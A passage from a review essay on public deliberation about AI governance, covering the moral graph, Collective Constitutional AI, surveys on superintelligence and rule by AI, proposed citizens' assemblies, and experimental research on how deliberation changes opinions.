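The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, a method developed for ranking web pages. If many people judge A wiser than B, and a few judge D wiser than A, PageRank gives D some of the credit that A earned, whereas a simple count of votes would favour A. For example, in the abortion scenario, the value that women with experience of the question had most often expressed, "Informed Autonomy", rose in the PageRank order as more people took part. It fell slightly when the researchers just counted votes.

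The moral graph comes nearer to measuring reflection than a Polis vote does. A vote records what someone wants now, whereas participants in the moral graph judge whether a person who changed their mind had learned something. Yudkowsky's Fred would give up box A as soon as he heard that the diamond was in box B, and the moral graph is an attempt to find changes of that kind in people's values. The two methods can give different results. Voters in Collective Constitutional AI wanted answers that reflect "all sides of a situation", while participants in the moral graph judged it wiser to help users articulate their own understanding than to give them a list of viewpoints. The contrast is only suggestive, because different people were answering different questions, but it is the sort of difference one would expect if reflection improved popular principles.

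However, participants judged changes in a fictional person, and nobody checked whether the participants had changed in the same way. The median participant spent 15 minutes on the whole exercise. GPT-4 also wrote each story to make the change look like a gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. They could test this by showing other participants a reversed story, in which a parent who relied on curiosity learns that discipline matters more deeply. If most people approved of that change too, the arrows would mainly show how persuasive GPT-4 is.

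The process may also create agreement by leaving out what people disagree about. One participant, a Christian who opposed abortion, received a card called "Religious Adherence", which told ChatGPT to help users follow their religious beliefs. She objected that she could not encourage anyone to follow a false religion. The chatbot asked her twice more whether the card was right. She finally answered "Yes but only with fellow Christians", and it thanked her for submitting her value. She seems to have had a clear and considered view that the card left out, though Klingefjord and colleagues publish the conversation as an example of how the interview gets beneath ideology.

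The most impressive figure, 89%, is also open to question because it is reported in two ways. The researchers showed participants their own value between one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and 89% agreed that theirs was in a fair position. Elsewhere, the same 89% appears as the share of people who endorsed the wiser value over their own. These are different results, since someone can accept a ranking as fair and still prefer their own value.

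None of the three scenarios was about human control of AI, which came up only as respect for the user's own decisions, as in "Informed Autonomy". But the method would suit the subject well. For example, participants could read about a fictional manager who first insists that a person must make every hiring decision, and later accepts that software may decide as long as rejected applicants can appeal to a person. They would then say whether she had become wiser. Other participants would read about a manager who moves in the opposite direction. The answers would show whether people see giving up some control as a sign of wisdom or as a mistake, which we can't learn from the Norwegian poll or the public constitution.

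### OpenAI's projects and later work

The moral graph was one of the projects that OpenAI funded in 2023 through its Democratic Inputs to AI programme, which supported teams testing ways to involve the public. Many of the teams looked for statements on which people agree. *Bringing AI Participation Down to Scale* (2024), a critical comment on the programme, describes an exception, the Recursive Public project, led by the think tank Chatham House and the Taiwanese civic group vTaiwan. Its team worried that a search for consensus hides the variety of people's opinions, so it used language models to sort statements by theme and displayed them all in a coloured diagram. vTaiwan's representatives said they treat such statements as a way to start negotiations in person, not as the outcome.

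Another experiment from the same year shows the kind of policy that a search for consensus tends to produce. In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023), participants used AI tools to develop policies for chatbots on subjects such as vaccine information. Support for individual clauses ranged from 63% to 95%, and the policies were closer to readable guidelines than to technical rules. One clause, for example, barred the chatbot from producing misinformation about conflicts that looks like credible news, but left open who should oversee the chatbot.

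OpenAI later used public input in its own work on the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. In February 2025 it reported pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. That August it published *Collective alignment* (2025), for which it surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide and compared their views with the Model Spec. Respondents largely agreed with the Spec, and OpenAI adopted some changes where they didn't.

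OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents this work as a way to "help keep humanity in control" of how AI is used and how its behaviour is shaped. The survey supports the weaker claim that the public had some influence, since participants gave their views and OpenAI decided what to do about them. If the public had authority over AI development, it could overrule the company. The survey was also about how OpenAI's models should behave, so broad agreement with the Model Spec doesn't show that participants thought OpenAI should write it, or that they didn't want legal limits on the company.

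CIP turned its method into a tool that any community can use. CIP's *Community Models* describes trials with Sri Lankan journalists, Nigerian digital influencers and people returning to society after long prison sentences. The former prisoners produced a rule that the chatbot should always tell users to contact a lawyer before a parole officer, because a parole officer can use what they say against them. Outside experts would have been unlikely to think of this rule. All three groups finished their constitutions, but their members then made little use of the chatbots. Anyone who wants a personal chatbot to behave differently can ask it to.

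CIP concluded that shared rules matter more where individuals can't adjust a system themselves, as when a hospital uses AI to decide which patients to treat first or a court uses it to manage cases. These are the situations that raise the question of whether humans should review decisions about people. If a thousand people wrote rules for a hospital's system, they would probably say a lot about when a doctor must step in.

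The form of the companies' constitutions has also changed since 2023. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) still lists a few things Claude should never do, but most of it sets out factors for the model to weigh in reaching "holistic judgments". It's harder to see how members of the public would vote on a long explanation of how to balance competing considerations than on a one-line rule, and they might need to discuss particular cases instead.

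### Whether voting on statements is deliberation

Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic described as "an online deliberation process", wasn't deliberative by the standards of the polls and juries in earlier sections. Participants got instructions and a page of frequently asked questions, but no balanced briefing or experts, and they couldn't reply to one another. The organisers didn't ask anyone the same question twice, so nobody knows whether reading other people's statements changed anyone's opinions.

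Participants approved a rule that the chatbot should give the response that is "least scary". When the researchers asked the public model for a very scary story about death, it refused, while the model trained on Anthropic's constitution wrote one. Probably few of the people who voted for the rule wanted it to rule out scary stories, and a few minutes of discussion might have been enough for someone to raise the problem. Participants also never considered what the principle against AI leading humans would require them to give up, such as navigation systems that tell drivers where to turn.

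Critics can also object that the organisers strongly influenced the result. They wrote the seed statements, removed some statements, merged others and reworded everything that was left. They also based the cutoff on the length of Anthropic's own constitution. If that had been longer, the public's constitution would have been longer too and might have included obedience.

Huang and colleagues openly acknowledge most of this. They say they selected statements by formula rather than taste, that several people merged the statements independently and then agreed on the result, and that they published their data and code so others can choose differently. They doubt that the seeds mattered much among 275 statements. CIP adds that it cares more about the process than the resulting model, because the process may be one of the first in which members of the public deliberately directed a language model's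 behaviour as a group. These are good answers to the charge of manipulation. The researchers largely concede the criticism about deliberation, writing that discussion between participants "could also yield a more reflective public voice".

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 746 people helped divide a budget between AI safety priorities in three ways. They joined a text discussion themselves, had an AI agent interview them and then speak for them in the discussion, or were interviewed by a single AI model that wrote the budget alone. Participants changed their policy views significantly in all three, but more when they joined the discussion themselves than when an agent spoke for them. The other speakers in the discussion were all AI agents playing invented people, so the result shows the effect of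 arguing a case, not of meeting fellow citizens.

Anthis and colleagues also found a reason to be wary of easy consensus. Before recruiting any people, they ran 1,000 discussions in which agents representing simulated people had to write a policy on large groups of AI agents working together. The agents reached agreement at the earliest possible moment every time, and the simulated people were readily satisfied with the wording. Real disagreement appeared only when the researchers made them divide a fixed budget between priorities. Some of the 1,000 policies required human approval for high-stakes actions, but this isn't evidence about what people want, because no person had asked for it. The pattern of easy agreement without trade-offs does fit Collective Constitutional AI, whose participants could approve as many principles as they liked without having to choose between them.

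The 746 human participants considered agents that spoke for them useful and fair, and preferred these agents to a single AI that wrote the policy alone. Most still preferred to speak for themselves.

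## Surveys, public events and proposed assemblies on superintelligence and rule by AI

The mini-publics in the earlier sections considered chatbots, AI agents, software in public services, and rules for all three. None appears to have considered whether anyone should build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, or whether AI should ever govern. No randomly chosen group of citizens seems to have considered whether democracies should allow anyone even to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most intellectual work as well as a person. Lazar and Pascal raise that question in a policy brief for Harvard's Ash Center.

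The closest thing to a citizens' assembly was a study group run by Project Save the World, an organisation concerned with global threats, which held five weekly discussions on AI in late 2025. Peace Magazine's *Deliberating About Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents the discussions as a good example of how citizens' assemblies work, but the participants were the organisation's own members, who had signed up and promised to read in advance. Evidence of what people think about superintelligence and rule by AI therefore has to come from surveys and one public lecture.

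### Better decisions than politicians make

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which helped run the public constitution experiment with Anthropic, also runs international online surveys called the Global Dialogues. In the sixth round, about eight in ten participants preferred AI systems that ask before acting in high-stakes settings, according to findings CIP gave to the Industry-Wide Forum. Yet 38% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives. In the ninth round, which surveyed 1,103 people from 69 countries, 36.6% agreed.

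The two sixth-round figures add up to about 118%, so at least 18% of participants must have given both answers. The answers don't necessarily contradict each other, because the second question compares AI with politicians, and someone with a very low opinion of politicians can believe AI would do better without thinking highly of it. Participants trusted family doctors most and AI chatbots second, and they trusted elected representatives, civil servants and social media platforms least.

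The question was also about what AI *could* do, and people may think AI could make better decisions than politicians without wanting it to decide. When CIP asked in the ninth round how participants would most like their community's decisions handled, only 3.7% wanted an AI to decide for them. Even if everyone in that 3.7% thought AI could outdo politicians, about nine in ten of the participants who thought so wanted some other arrangement. The most popular choice, at 49.7%, was an AI that helps people understand the issues while they decide for themselves.

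Only 8.4% of participants wanted another human to decide for them, and 3.7% wanted the AI to. About three in ten of those who wanted to leave the decision to somebody else therefore chose the AI. Participants rejected delegation much more clearly than they rejected AI, so the 3.7% is weaker evidence against rule by AI than it looks.

CIP came closer to separating the wish for human control from concern about safety by asking participants to assume that AI decides more accurately than humans. On that assumption, 70.6% said AI should never set a criminal sentence and 65.8% said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under. The separation was incomplete because the question didn't rule out an AI that turns against people. Still, this is the most direct evidence available on rule by AI, and it suggests that most participants had some objection besides error. In every demographic group,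 at least 45% endorsed the view that humans should decide because they, unlike AI, are the ones affected.

That leaves 34.2% who didn't say "never" about the rules everyone lives under, close to the 36.6% who thought AI could decide better than politicians. CIP's summary doesn't break down one answer by the other, so the two groups may be largely the same people or mostly different ones. If they are largely the same, around a third of participants might accept some form of rule by AI.

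Someone who agrees that AI could make better decisions than politicians can no longer defend keeping politicians in charge on the grounds that they are more competent. But they haven't agreed that AI should have authority, that such an arrangement should be permanent, or that AI would do better than citizens deciding for themselves.

CIP calls the two possibilities "democratic surrender" and "democratic empowerment", which makes its preference plain. It recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money, and 67% of them were under 35. Participants could vote on one another's ideas, but they had no balanced briefing, no experts to question and no second questionnaire. CIP warns that attitudes to delegation may change over time. Already, 26.6% would let an AI represent their arguments at a meeting, and 9.5% would let it attend in their place.

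### Ordinary opinion on superintelligence

Most surveys on superintelligence come from advocacy organisations. The AI Policy Institute, which favours stricter oversight, found in its June 2026 poll that 82% of likely US voters agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it, while 8% disagreed. When the same voters had to choose between a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's and mandatory safety standards, 66% chose the standards and 21% chose the ban. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% chose the ban.

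At least 48% of voters must have agreed that companies should wait and then preferred standards to a ban. The two answers are consistent if these voters believed that standards would work, since the standards included guardrails to stop AI from evading human control. The ban would also have covered systems well short of superhuman intelligence. The poll is good evidence that voters want powerful AI under control, but whether they would stop its development to achieve that depends on what other options they have.

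In the Future of Life Institute's *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026), 1,004 likely voters chose between opposing statements, and more than eight in ten backed human oversight of AI systems. Asking people to choose between two statements is better than asking them to agree with one, but the institute chose the pairs, and it campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

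In its 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, the Future of Life Institute calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The institute released a poll with its announcement, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. Anthony Aguirre, its executive director, said that AI developers had never asked humanity whether this was OK, but that the institute had asked and people found it unacceptable. The statement gives no way to measure public buy-in, so it isn't clear which result would count if a survey and a mini-public gave different answers.

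A poll by the magazine The Argument gives a reason not to rely on surveys alone. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI among their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of the voters who thought extinction likely left AI out of their top two.

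"Don't care" is probably too strong, since people may think extinction is far off or that they can do nothing about it. But many seem to have picked an answer about extinction without relating it to anything else they believe. If deliberation made them relate it to their other beliefs, which it could, they might demand much more control over AI, or decide that they had never really thought extinction likely.

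The best academic baseline comes from *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, in which the political scientists Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents read a balanced summary of AI's benefits and risks in the workplace, in policing or in war, then chose between pairs of invented regulatory proposals. The proposals varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international.

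Respondents chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. They also preferred governments to companies and international rules to national ones, but these preferences were only about a quarter as strong. The preference for safety was statistically significant in every country except China. Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by companies.

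None of the proposals concerned superintelligence, so the study is about ordinary public authority over AI. But it suggests that a large majority for "control" in a poll with no trade-offs can hide a more moderate preference. Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people who knew more about AI were more in favour of regulating it. In Norway, people who learned about AI became more willing to let public services use it. The two findings are compatible, because someone may want public services to use AI and also want the law to regulate it.

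### Hearing both sides before answering

*Americans on Artificial Intelligence*, from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, surveyed 1,202 US adults in July and August 2025. It gave them background information and then specific proposals, most with arguments for and against. Respondents rated how convincing each argument was before giving their own view. The survey took about 20 minutes.

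One proposal would require AI programs that make important decisions about people, for example on loans, jobs or medical cover, to pass tests before anyone could use them. Respondents read five arguments for the proposal and five against. Between 77% and 84% found each supporting argument convincing, compared with 59% to 69% for each opposing argument. The strongest objection was that federal officials could build their own biases into the tests. After reading the arguments, 79% favoured the proposal, and 78% favoured government audits of programs already in use.

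Support for testing therefore remains high after people are given a fair statement of the case against it. The researchers didn't ask for an opinion beforehand, so we don't know how much the arguments reduced support. As a rough comparison, 71% of respondents in the AI Policy Institute's poll supported mandatory safety testing before release and 13% opposed it, so about 85% of those with an opinion were in favor. The 79% is a little lower, but the proposals, samples and dates all differ.

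The most interesting result for human control is that 74% favoured a treaty under which AI could find a target and lock onto it, but a human would have to decide whether to fire. Support was this high even though 60% found it a convincing objection that AI weapons would be more accurate than soldiers and would probably kill fewer civilians, and 64% found it a convincing objection that a weapon should be legal if it can tell civilians from enemies at least as well as a human can.

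At least 38% of respondents must have found the second argument convincing and still supported the treaty. Some of them probably think a person should make the decision to kill, however good the machine is. Others may have worried about malfunctions or hacking, which another argument mentioned. The Belgian panel, which was much smaller and had far more time to think, was more willing to let a machine decide in war.

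The background text mentioned experts who fear that highly autonomous AI could become uncontrollable, and the researchers told respondents they would address long-term concerns later. None of the proposals that followed dealt with superintelligence. The method would suit questions about superintelligence, since it costs much less than an assembly and makes people consider objections they might not have thought of. It can't replace discussion, because respondents had nobody to question and never had to defend an answer.

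### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that models trained on human writing might find human values easier to understand. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 audience members gave just before and just after the event.

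The main question was how likely AI is to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming that companies develop it largely unimpeded. Respondents chose one of seven ranges. The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the mean, calculated from the range midpoints, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 left it unchanged. The share who agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%.

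How much people moved depended on how much they already knew about the argument, by their own account. (The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing at all about it.)

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
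| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that such events can change newcomers' minds. But if the event had brought newcomers closer to a well-informed view, their estimates should have moved towards those of people who knew the subject. The groups started with similar estimates, and afterwards people less familiar with the subject gave higher estimates than those more familiar with it. Newcomers may not yet have heard the best replies to the arguments. This is suggestive at best, because only ten people in the room described themselves as experts.

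The lack of a control group matters less here than in most of the deliberative polls, because news is unlikely to change opinions within an hour. The audience is a bigger problem, because its members chose to spend an evening on a book with that title and arrived with a median estimate of about 50%. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median was 5% on nearly the same question, which didn't include the assumption about unimpeded companies. In a national poll that year, 70% of US voters agreed that the risk should be a global priority, compared with 93% of the Harvard audience before the talk.

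Soares, who co-wrote both the book and the study, was the only expert on stage at Harvard. The moderator put objections to him, but he had the last word on each one. A balanced mini-public would have had an audience drawn by lot and a second expert arguing that the danger is small or manageable. Researchers could test how much the arguments themselves mattered by repeating the evening with a sceptical speaker and the same moderator. If newcomers then lowered their estimates by 12 points, the first result would mainly show that newcomers tend to believe whoever is speaking.

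The questionnaire also had no question about what people wanted. Someone who fears extinction has a strong reason to want humans in control, but that reason would disappear if AI became safe. We can't tell from the audience's answers whether they would want humans to direct the long-run future in that case.

### Plans for a deliberation on advanced AI

People have proposed mini-publics on AGI since at least February 2019. *Deliberative Polling* (qfrerichs, 2019), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposed a Stanford-style deliberative poll. The agenda could come from questions AI researchers wanted to ask the public, such as which responsibilities we should never transfer to machines. The poll would have no formal authority, but its results would go to the media and help the people who design AI systems.

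The case for the poll was that the public had hardly any opinion on AI to measure. In a survey by the Center for the Governance of AI, around 40% of respondents were neutral on AI development or didn't know, even after reading some information. Respondents also rated AI the least likely and least harmful of 15 global risks. This case is now weaker because recent polls find few people without a view. A better reason, based on Jain's figures, is that people hold alarming beliefs about AI but give them little weight.

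The political theorist Hélène Landemore proposes a much larger process. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) made an early case for it in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, and Landemore sets out a three-stage version in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. In the first stage, AI companies would ask hundreds of millions of their users what they want from AI "if anything", what it should never do, and who should govern it. AI models would combine the answers into a draft constitution within months. In the second, people would discuss the draft with one another online. In the third, citizens' assemblies in every country, with referendums where possible, would feed into a global assembly, convened by the United Nations, that could ratify, amend or replace the draft.

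No court could enforce the result. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments violate daily but which campaigners have used for decades to hold them to account. Countries that refused to take part might lose access to joint safety research or to agreements on chip supply.

She admits that the users of a few chatbots don't represent humanity, but replies that most early democratic constitutions excluded women, and later generations corrected them instead of throwing them out. She also cites an Economist analysis in which 25 AI models often showed more extreme values than the average person in any of 88 countries, and she wants people to check the models' work in the later stages. AI companies would be collecting and summarising the public's views on who should control those companies, so a sceptic could reasonably ask for someone else to write the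 first draft.

In September 2026 Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, proposed a global assembly with a narrower job. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) would have it decide how fast companies develop the most advanced systems. Its members would reflect humanity's diversity, and it would be independent of AI companies and national governments. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had just said that the pace should ease, but neither the companies nor the governments in Washington and Beijing want to slow down alone.

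Landemore and Tang compare the situation to a stag hunt, a problem from game theory. The hunters catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but any hunter who doubts the others will chase a hare instead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shared slowdown is worth 4 to each country, racing is worth 3 whatever the rival does, and slowing down alone is worth 0. If a country believes its rival will slow down with probability *p*, slowing down is worth 4*p* on average, which beats racing only if *p* is above 75%. Each country would therefore slow down without being forced if it had good enough reason to trust the other.

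The argument fails if a lead is worth more than a shared slowdown. If racing were worth 5 to a country whose rival had slowed down, racing would be the better choice at every value of *p*, and no reassurance would help. Landemore and Tang reply that a lead in unsafe AI might ruin everyone, including the leader. The argument therefore depends largely on whether governments believe this.

Trust requires someone to check that companies keep to the agreed pace. Landemore and Tang doubt that evaluators who are engaged by the companies and apply the companies' own risk thresholds could reassure a rival government. They intend the assembly to be a witness that all sides find credible. Its members couldn't inspect a data center, but they could set the standard that evaluators apply. A government that distrusts foreign evaluators may also distrust a foreign assembly. Lundgren and Tallberg's survey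 is discouraging here, since Chinese respondents preferred national regulation of AI and Americans had no clear preference.

Tang's model for choosing and running an assembly is Taiwan's 2024 deliberation on false information, which began with text messages to random phone numbers. As Tang describes it, AI only facilitates the discussion, and participants must convince the nine other people at their table before their idea goes any further. This requirement filters out careless proposals, but it would also filter out serious minority positions. If one person in ten wanted to stop AI development permanently, or to hand government over to AI, the final report might never mention it.

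The Citizens' Track, a campaign coordinated by the British organisation Connected by Data, aims to give the public a place in an existing process, the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The first of these yearly meetings took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. All member states can attend, and governments exchange ideas there with companies, researchers and campaigners. In *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, Davies argues that AI governance will lack legitimacy unless public participation is built in. According to the summary published by the Social Science Research Council, the campaign's white paper calls for "docking points" where officials would hear and respond to the results of public deliberations around the world.

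Connected by Data's *Towards a Citizens Track on AI Governance* lists three formats: short community conversations, longer community assemblies, and formal citizens' assemblies. Recruitment would differ between them, so only some of the groups would be mini-publics. Citizens' Track on AI scheduled workshops in September 2026 to design a toolkit for the community assemblies. The campaign emphasizes local decisions and people's own experience of AI, so it may produce good evidence about schools and clinics, but superintelligence would come up only if someone put it on the agenda.

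### Speed, expertise and the right questions

An obvious objection to all these plans is that AI develops faster than assemblies can work. A citizens' assembly typically takes most of a year, and companies can release several generations of models in that time. Landemore's answer is a quick first stage, which would at least produce a draft if time runs out. DemocracyNext's *AI governance* suggests that deliberation may be a way to intentionally slow things down just enough for decisions to be legitimate and safe. That works only if companies wait for the assembly, and none of the proposed assemblies would have the power to make them wait.

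Lack of expertise is a more serious problem for some tasks than for others. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, thinks an assembly is well suited to deciding what a society values and how much risk it will accept, and to judging afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. Xiyue thinks it is badly suited to investigating a technical incident, because that takes speed and specialist knowledge, and the details might be dangerous to share.

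Xiyue suggests that an assembly set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency. For instance, it might decide that the government may shut down a model that is evading its operators' control, even if hospitals depend on that model. Officials would then only have to judge whether the model was evading control.

The pace of frontier AI, the subject of Landemore and Tang's assembly, is partly a question of values and partly a technical one. The values question is how much danger to accept for the sake of new medicines. Experts disagree enormously about the technical question of how dangerous a particular pace would be. If an assembly decided to accept at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe, engineers who put the present risk below that would carry on, while Soares, who puts it higher, would stop everything.

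An assembly on pace might also have the same problem as the Brussels jury, whose members could say how an AI system should ration electricity but not whether it should. If its members could only choose between faster and slower, someone who never wanted superintelligence would have to vote for "slower" and would look like a cautious supporter. Landemore's consultation avoids this by including the words "if anything". Her broad questions give better evidence of what people want in the long run than a vote on pace would, although the vote would be easier to act on.

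Some people who worry about AI risk fear that a global assembly could come too early. In February 2025 the French organisation Missions Publiques announced an international coalition for deliberation on AI, with Yale and Stanford as partners. According to Democracy Without Borders, it planned local dialogues and a global deliberative poll involving a total of 10,000 citizens from more than 100 countries. *World citizen assembly about AI announcement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the programme of a pilot event in Paris mentioned safety only vaguely, and predicts that most of the assemblies will dilute the subject. The post compares this to a hypothetical world assembly on the climate in the early 1970s that concluded that air pollution was urgent and climate change could wait, a verdict politicians might then have quoted for decades.

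The author's main remedy was public education, so that assembly members would think to ask for experts on AI safety. The author also encouraged well-informed readers to consider joining as members wherever organisers relied on volunteers, but warned them not to hijack the discussion. If many of these readers joined, the assembly would start to resemble the audience at Harvard.

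## Experiments on how deliberation changes opinions

After a day of discussion, participants in the Norwegian poll became more favorable to using AI in parole decisions. They may have learned something about prediction software, in which case their new opinion might well last after more reflection, or they may have gone along with a group that seemed relaxed about it, in which case the change might not last beyond the day. The polls on AI can't show which happened. Most of the research that can help distinguish these explanations concerns other subjects, including an airport, a gas field and climate policy.

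### Information and discussion

People may do most of their rethinking privately, while they listen and read. In *When Does Deliberation Begin*, Goodin and Niemeyer (2003) studied an Australian citizens' jury on an environmental issue and found that jurors' attitudes changed more while they were receiving information than during the formal discussion. They call this private thinking "deliberation within" and suggest that it may matter far more than advocates of deliberation assume. But they studied only one jury, and if the information came first, jurors may have had little left to reconsider when the discussion began.

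Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues (2010), in *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, avoided this problem by varying the order of the discussions. In March 2002, 133 people from the area around New Haven, Connecticut, spent a weekend discussing whether to expand the local airport and whether towns should share the property tax they collect from new businesses. Everyone had received briefing materials on both issues. Eight small groups, chosen at random, discussed tax sharing on Saturday morning and the airport in the afternoon, and the other eight did the reverse. Participants answered the same questions before the weekend, after the morning session and at the end.

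The table shows the change in average support for voluntary or state-encouraged sharing over leaving each town in control of its own revenue, on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Period | Discussed sharing in the morning | Discussed sharing in the afternoon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to the end of the morning session | +0.313 | −0.012 |
| From then to the end of the weekend | +0.090 | +0.318 |

(One sentence in the manuscript swaps the two groups, but J-PAL's summary of the experiment, *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States*, confirms which group's opinions changed.) The people who had spent the morning discussing the airport had received the same briefing on revenue sharing and had as much time to talk about it at home, but their opinions hardly changed until they discussed it at the event.

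Discussing the airport, by contrast, had no clear effect on opinions about it. By the end of the morning, opinions had moved by 0.168 in the groups that had discussed it and by 0.085 in the others, a difference that could easily be chance, and neither moved much afterwards. Farrar and colleagues think this is because people had already heard the arguments. In the previous year, the main local newspaper had run 74 articles on the airport and mentioned revenue sharing only seven times.

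On this account, repeating the Norwegian poll today should produce smaller shifts than in 2022, because people now hear about AI constantly. But the New Haven participants also started out knowing more about the airport than about revenue sharing, whereas Americans have heard a great deal about AI and still did little better than guessing on the Rutgers test. Opinions on AI may therefore have more room to change than the amount of news coverage suggests.

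Farrar and colleagues also measured whether participants came to see the options in the same order. Take the four degrees of human involvement in a decision, which run in a line from AI alone to a human alone. Most people will have a favourite point on the line and like the other options less the further away they are. Political scientists call such preferences single-peaked. Someone who would accept full automation or no AI at all, but dislikes every mixture, doesn't fit the pattern. The researchers calculated

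S = m / n

where n is the number of participants and m is the largest number whose rankings all fit one common line. For revenue sharing, S rose from 0.52 to 0.80 over the weekend, and it rose mainly in whichever groups were discussing the issue at the time. This looks more like a better grasp of the choice than like simple conformity, although Farrar and colleagues note that people may just pick up the ordering that politicians use.

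Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues (2020), in *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse*, gave some people information without any discussion. After Tanzania discovered natural gas worth about fifteen times its annual GDP, they surveyed 2,001 adults across the country about what to do with it. They showed a random 702 of them a half-hour video with arguments for and against various policies. They also invited 401 of the viewers to two days of small-group discussions and expert panels in Dar es Salaam in April 2015, and 370 came. Some weeks later, interviewers reached 93% of the original sample by phone.

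The video alone had no significant effect on any of the five policy opinions the researchers measured. Among people also invited to the event, support for selling the gas abroad and for spending the money on social services over infrastructure each rose by almost 0.3 standard deviations. Support for cash handouts to households fell by about 0.3, and support for transparency rose by 0.14. A shift of 0.3 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 62nd percentile. Most people had wanted to spend the money soon instead of saving it, and two days of discussion did not change that.

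Sandefur and colleagues conclude that deliberation changed people's minds and information didn't. But the event also supplied information, because participants had two days to question experts. Knowledge of the gas discovery rose by 0.13 standard deviations among people who only watched the video and by more than 0.3 among those who also attended the event. The experiment shows that half an hour of video isn't enough to change people's minds, but not whether they need to discuss the issue with each other or just need more time and someone to question.

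The New Haven experiment has the same limitation, because each session combined group discussion with an expert panel. Information seems to have mattered a lot. Among participants who had just discussed revenue sharing, the share of correct answers to two factual questions about it rose by about 40 percentage points, compared with six among the other participants.

Learning facts doesn't necessarily change opinions, however. The Tanzanians who only saw the video learned something but kept their views. *Who Learns from Deliberative Minipublics* (Ársælsson and Gastil, 2025) pooled 13 survey experiments in which voters read a one-page statement by a citizens' panel about a ballot measure. Reading it improved factual knowledge in most groups of voters, but the researchers didn't test whether it changed anyone's vote.

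These results may mean that information changes opinions mainly when people have to use it. The Australian jurors knew as they listened that they would soon have to reach a view, whereas the Tanzanians who only watched the video had nothing to decide. If so, much of the change in a deliberative poll comes from thinking about reasons, and discussion matters partly because it makes people think about them.

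### Like-minded groups and mixed groups

Discussion can also move people for bad reasons. In a 2002 passage that Sandefur and colleagues quote, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein predicted that members of a group will end up more extreme in the direction they already leaned. Suppose seven people out of ten favour a ban on some use of AI. Most of the arguments they hear will be for the ban, members who want to be liked will avoid seeming lukewarm about it, and members will grow more confident as others agree with them. This could happen even if the ban were a bad idea.

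Sunstein, David Schkade and Reid Hastie tested the prediction in Colorado and published the results in 2007. They recruited about sixty people from Boulder, a liberal city, and Colorado Springs, a conservative one. Participants met in small groups with others from their own city to discuss climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Afterwards the Boulder groups were more liberal on all three issues and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative. Opinions within each group had also become more alike, even when people gave them anonymously.

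Organisers of deliberative polls try to prevent this by mixing groups randomly, providing balanced briefings and not asking for a joint verdict. Gelauff and colleagues list Stanford's rules for human moderators, who may not express opinions, add information or ask for a show of hands. Moderators may not correct false statements either, so a mistake can stand until somebody raises it with the experts. The online platform holds votes, but they are anonymous and only about procedure.

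The precautions seem to work. *Deliberative Distortions* examines 2,601 cases of a small group discussing an issue, from 21 deliberative polls, and finds no routine or strong tendency for groups to become more extreme, for members to become more alike, or for privileged members to pull the rest towards their own views. In Tanzania, where the majority opinion varied between groups by chance, neither that opinion nor the facilitator's predicted how members' views would change. Esterling, Fung and Lee (2019), in *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization*, randomly assigned people to groups to discuss US fiscal policy, and their results don't fit Sunstein's prediction either.

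In *Talking it out with others vs. deliberation within*, Landemore and Mercier draw on the theory that people reason mainly in order to argue, which explains why the mix of people matters so much. On this theory, people are good at finding support for their own views and bad at noticing the flaws in them, but much better at noticing the flaws in other people's. A group that disagrees therefore corrects its members' mistakes, while a group that agrees, or a person alone, tends to pile up reasons for one side.

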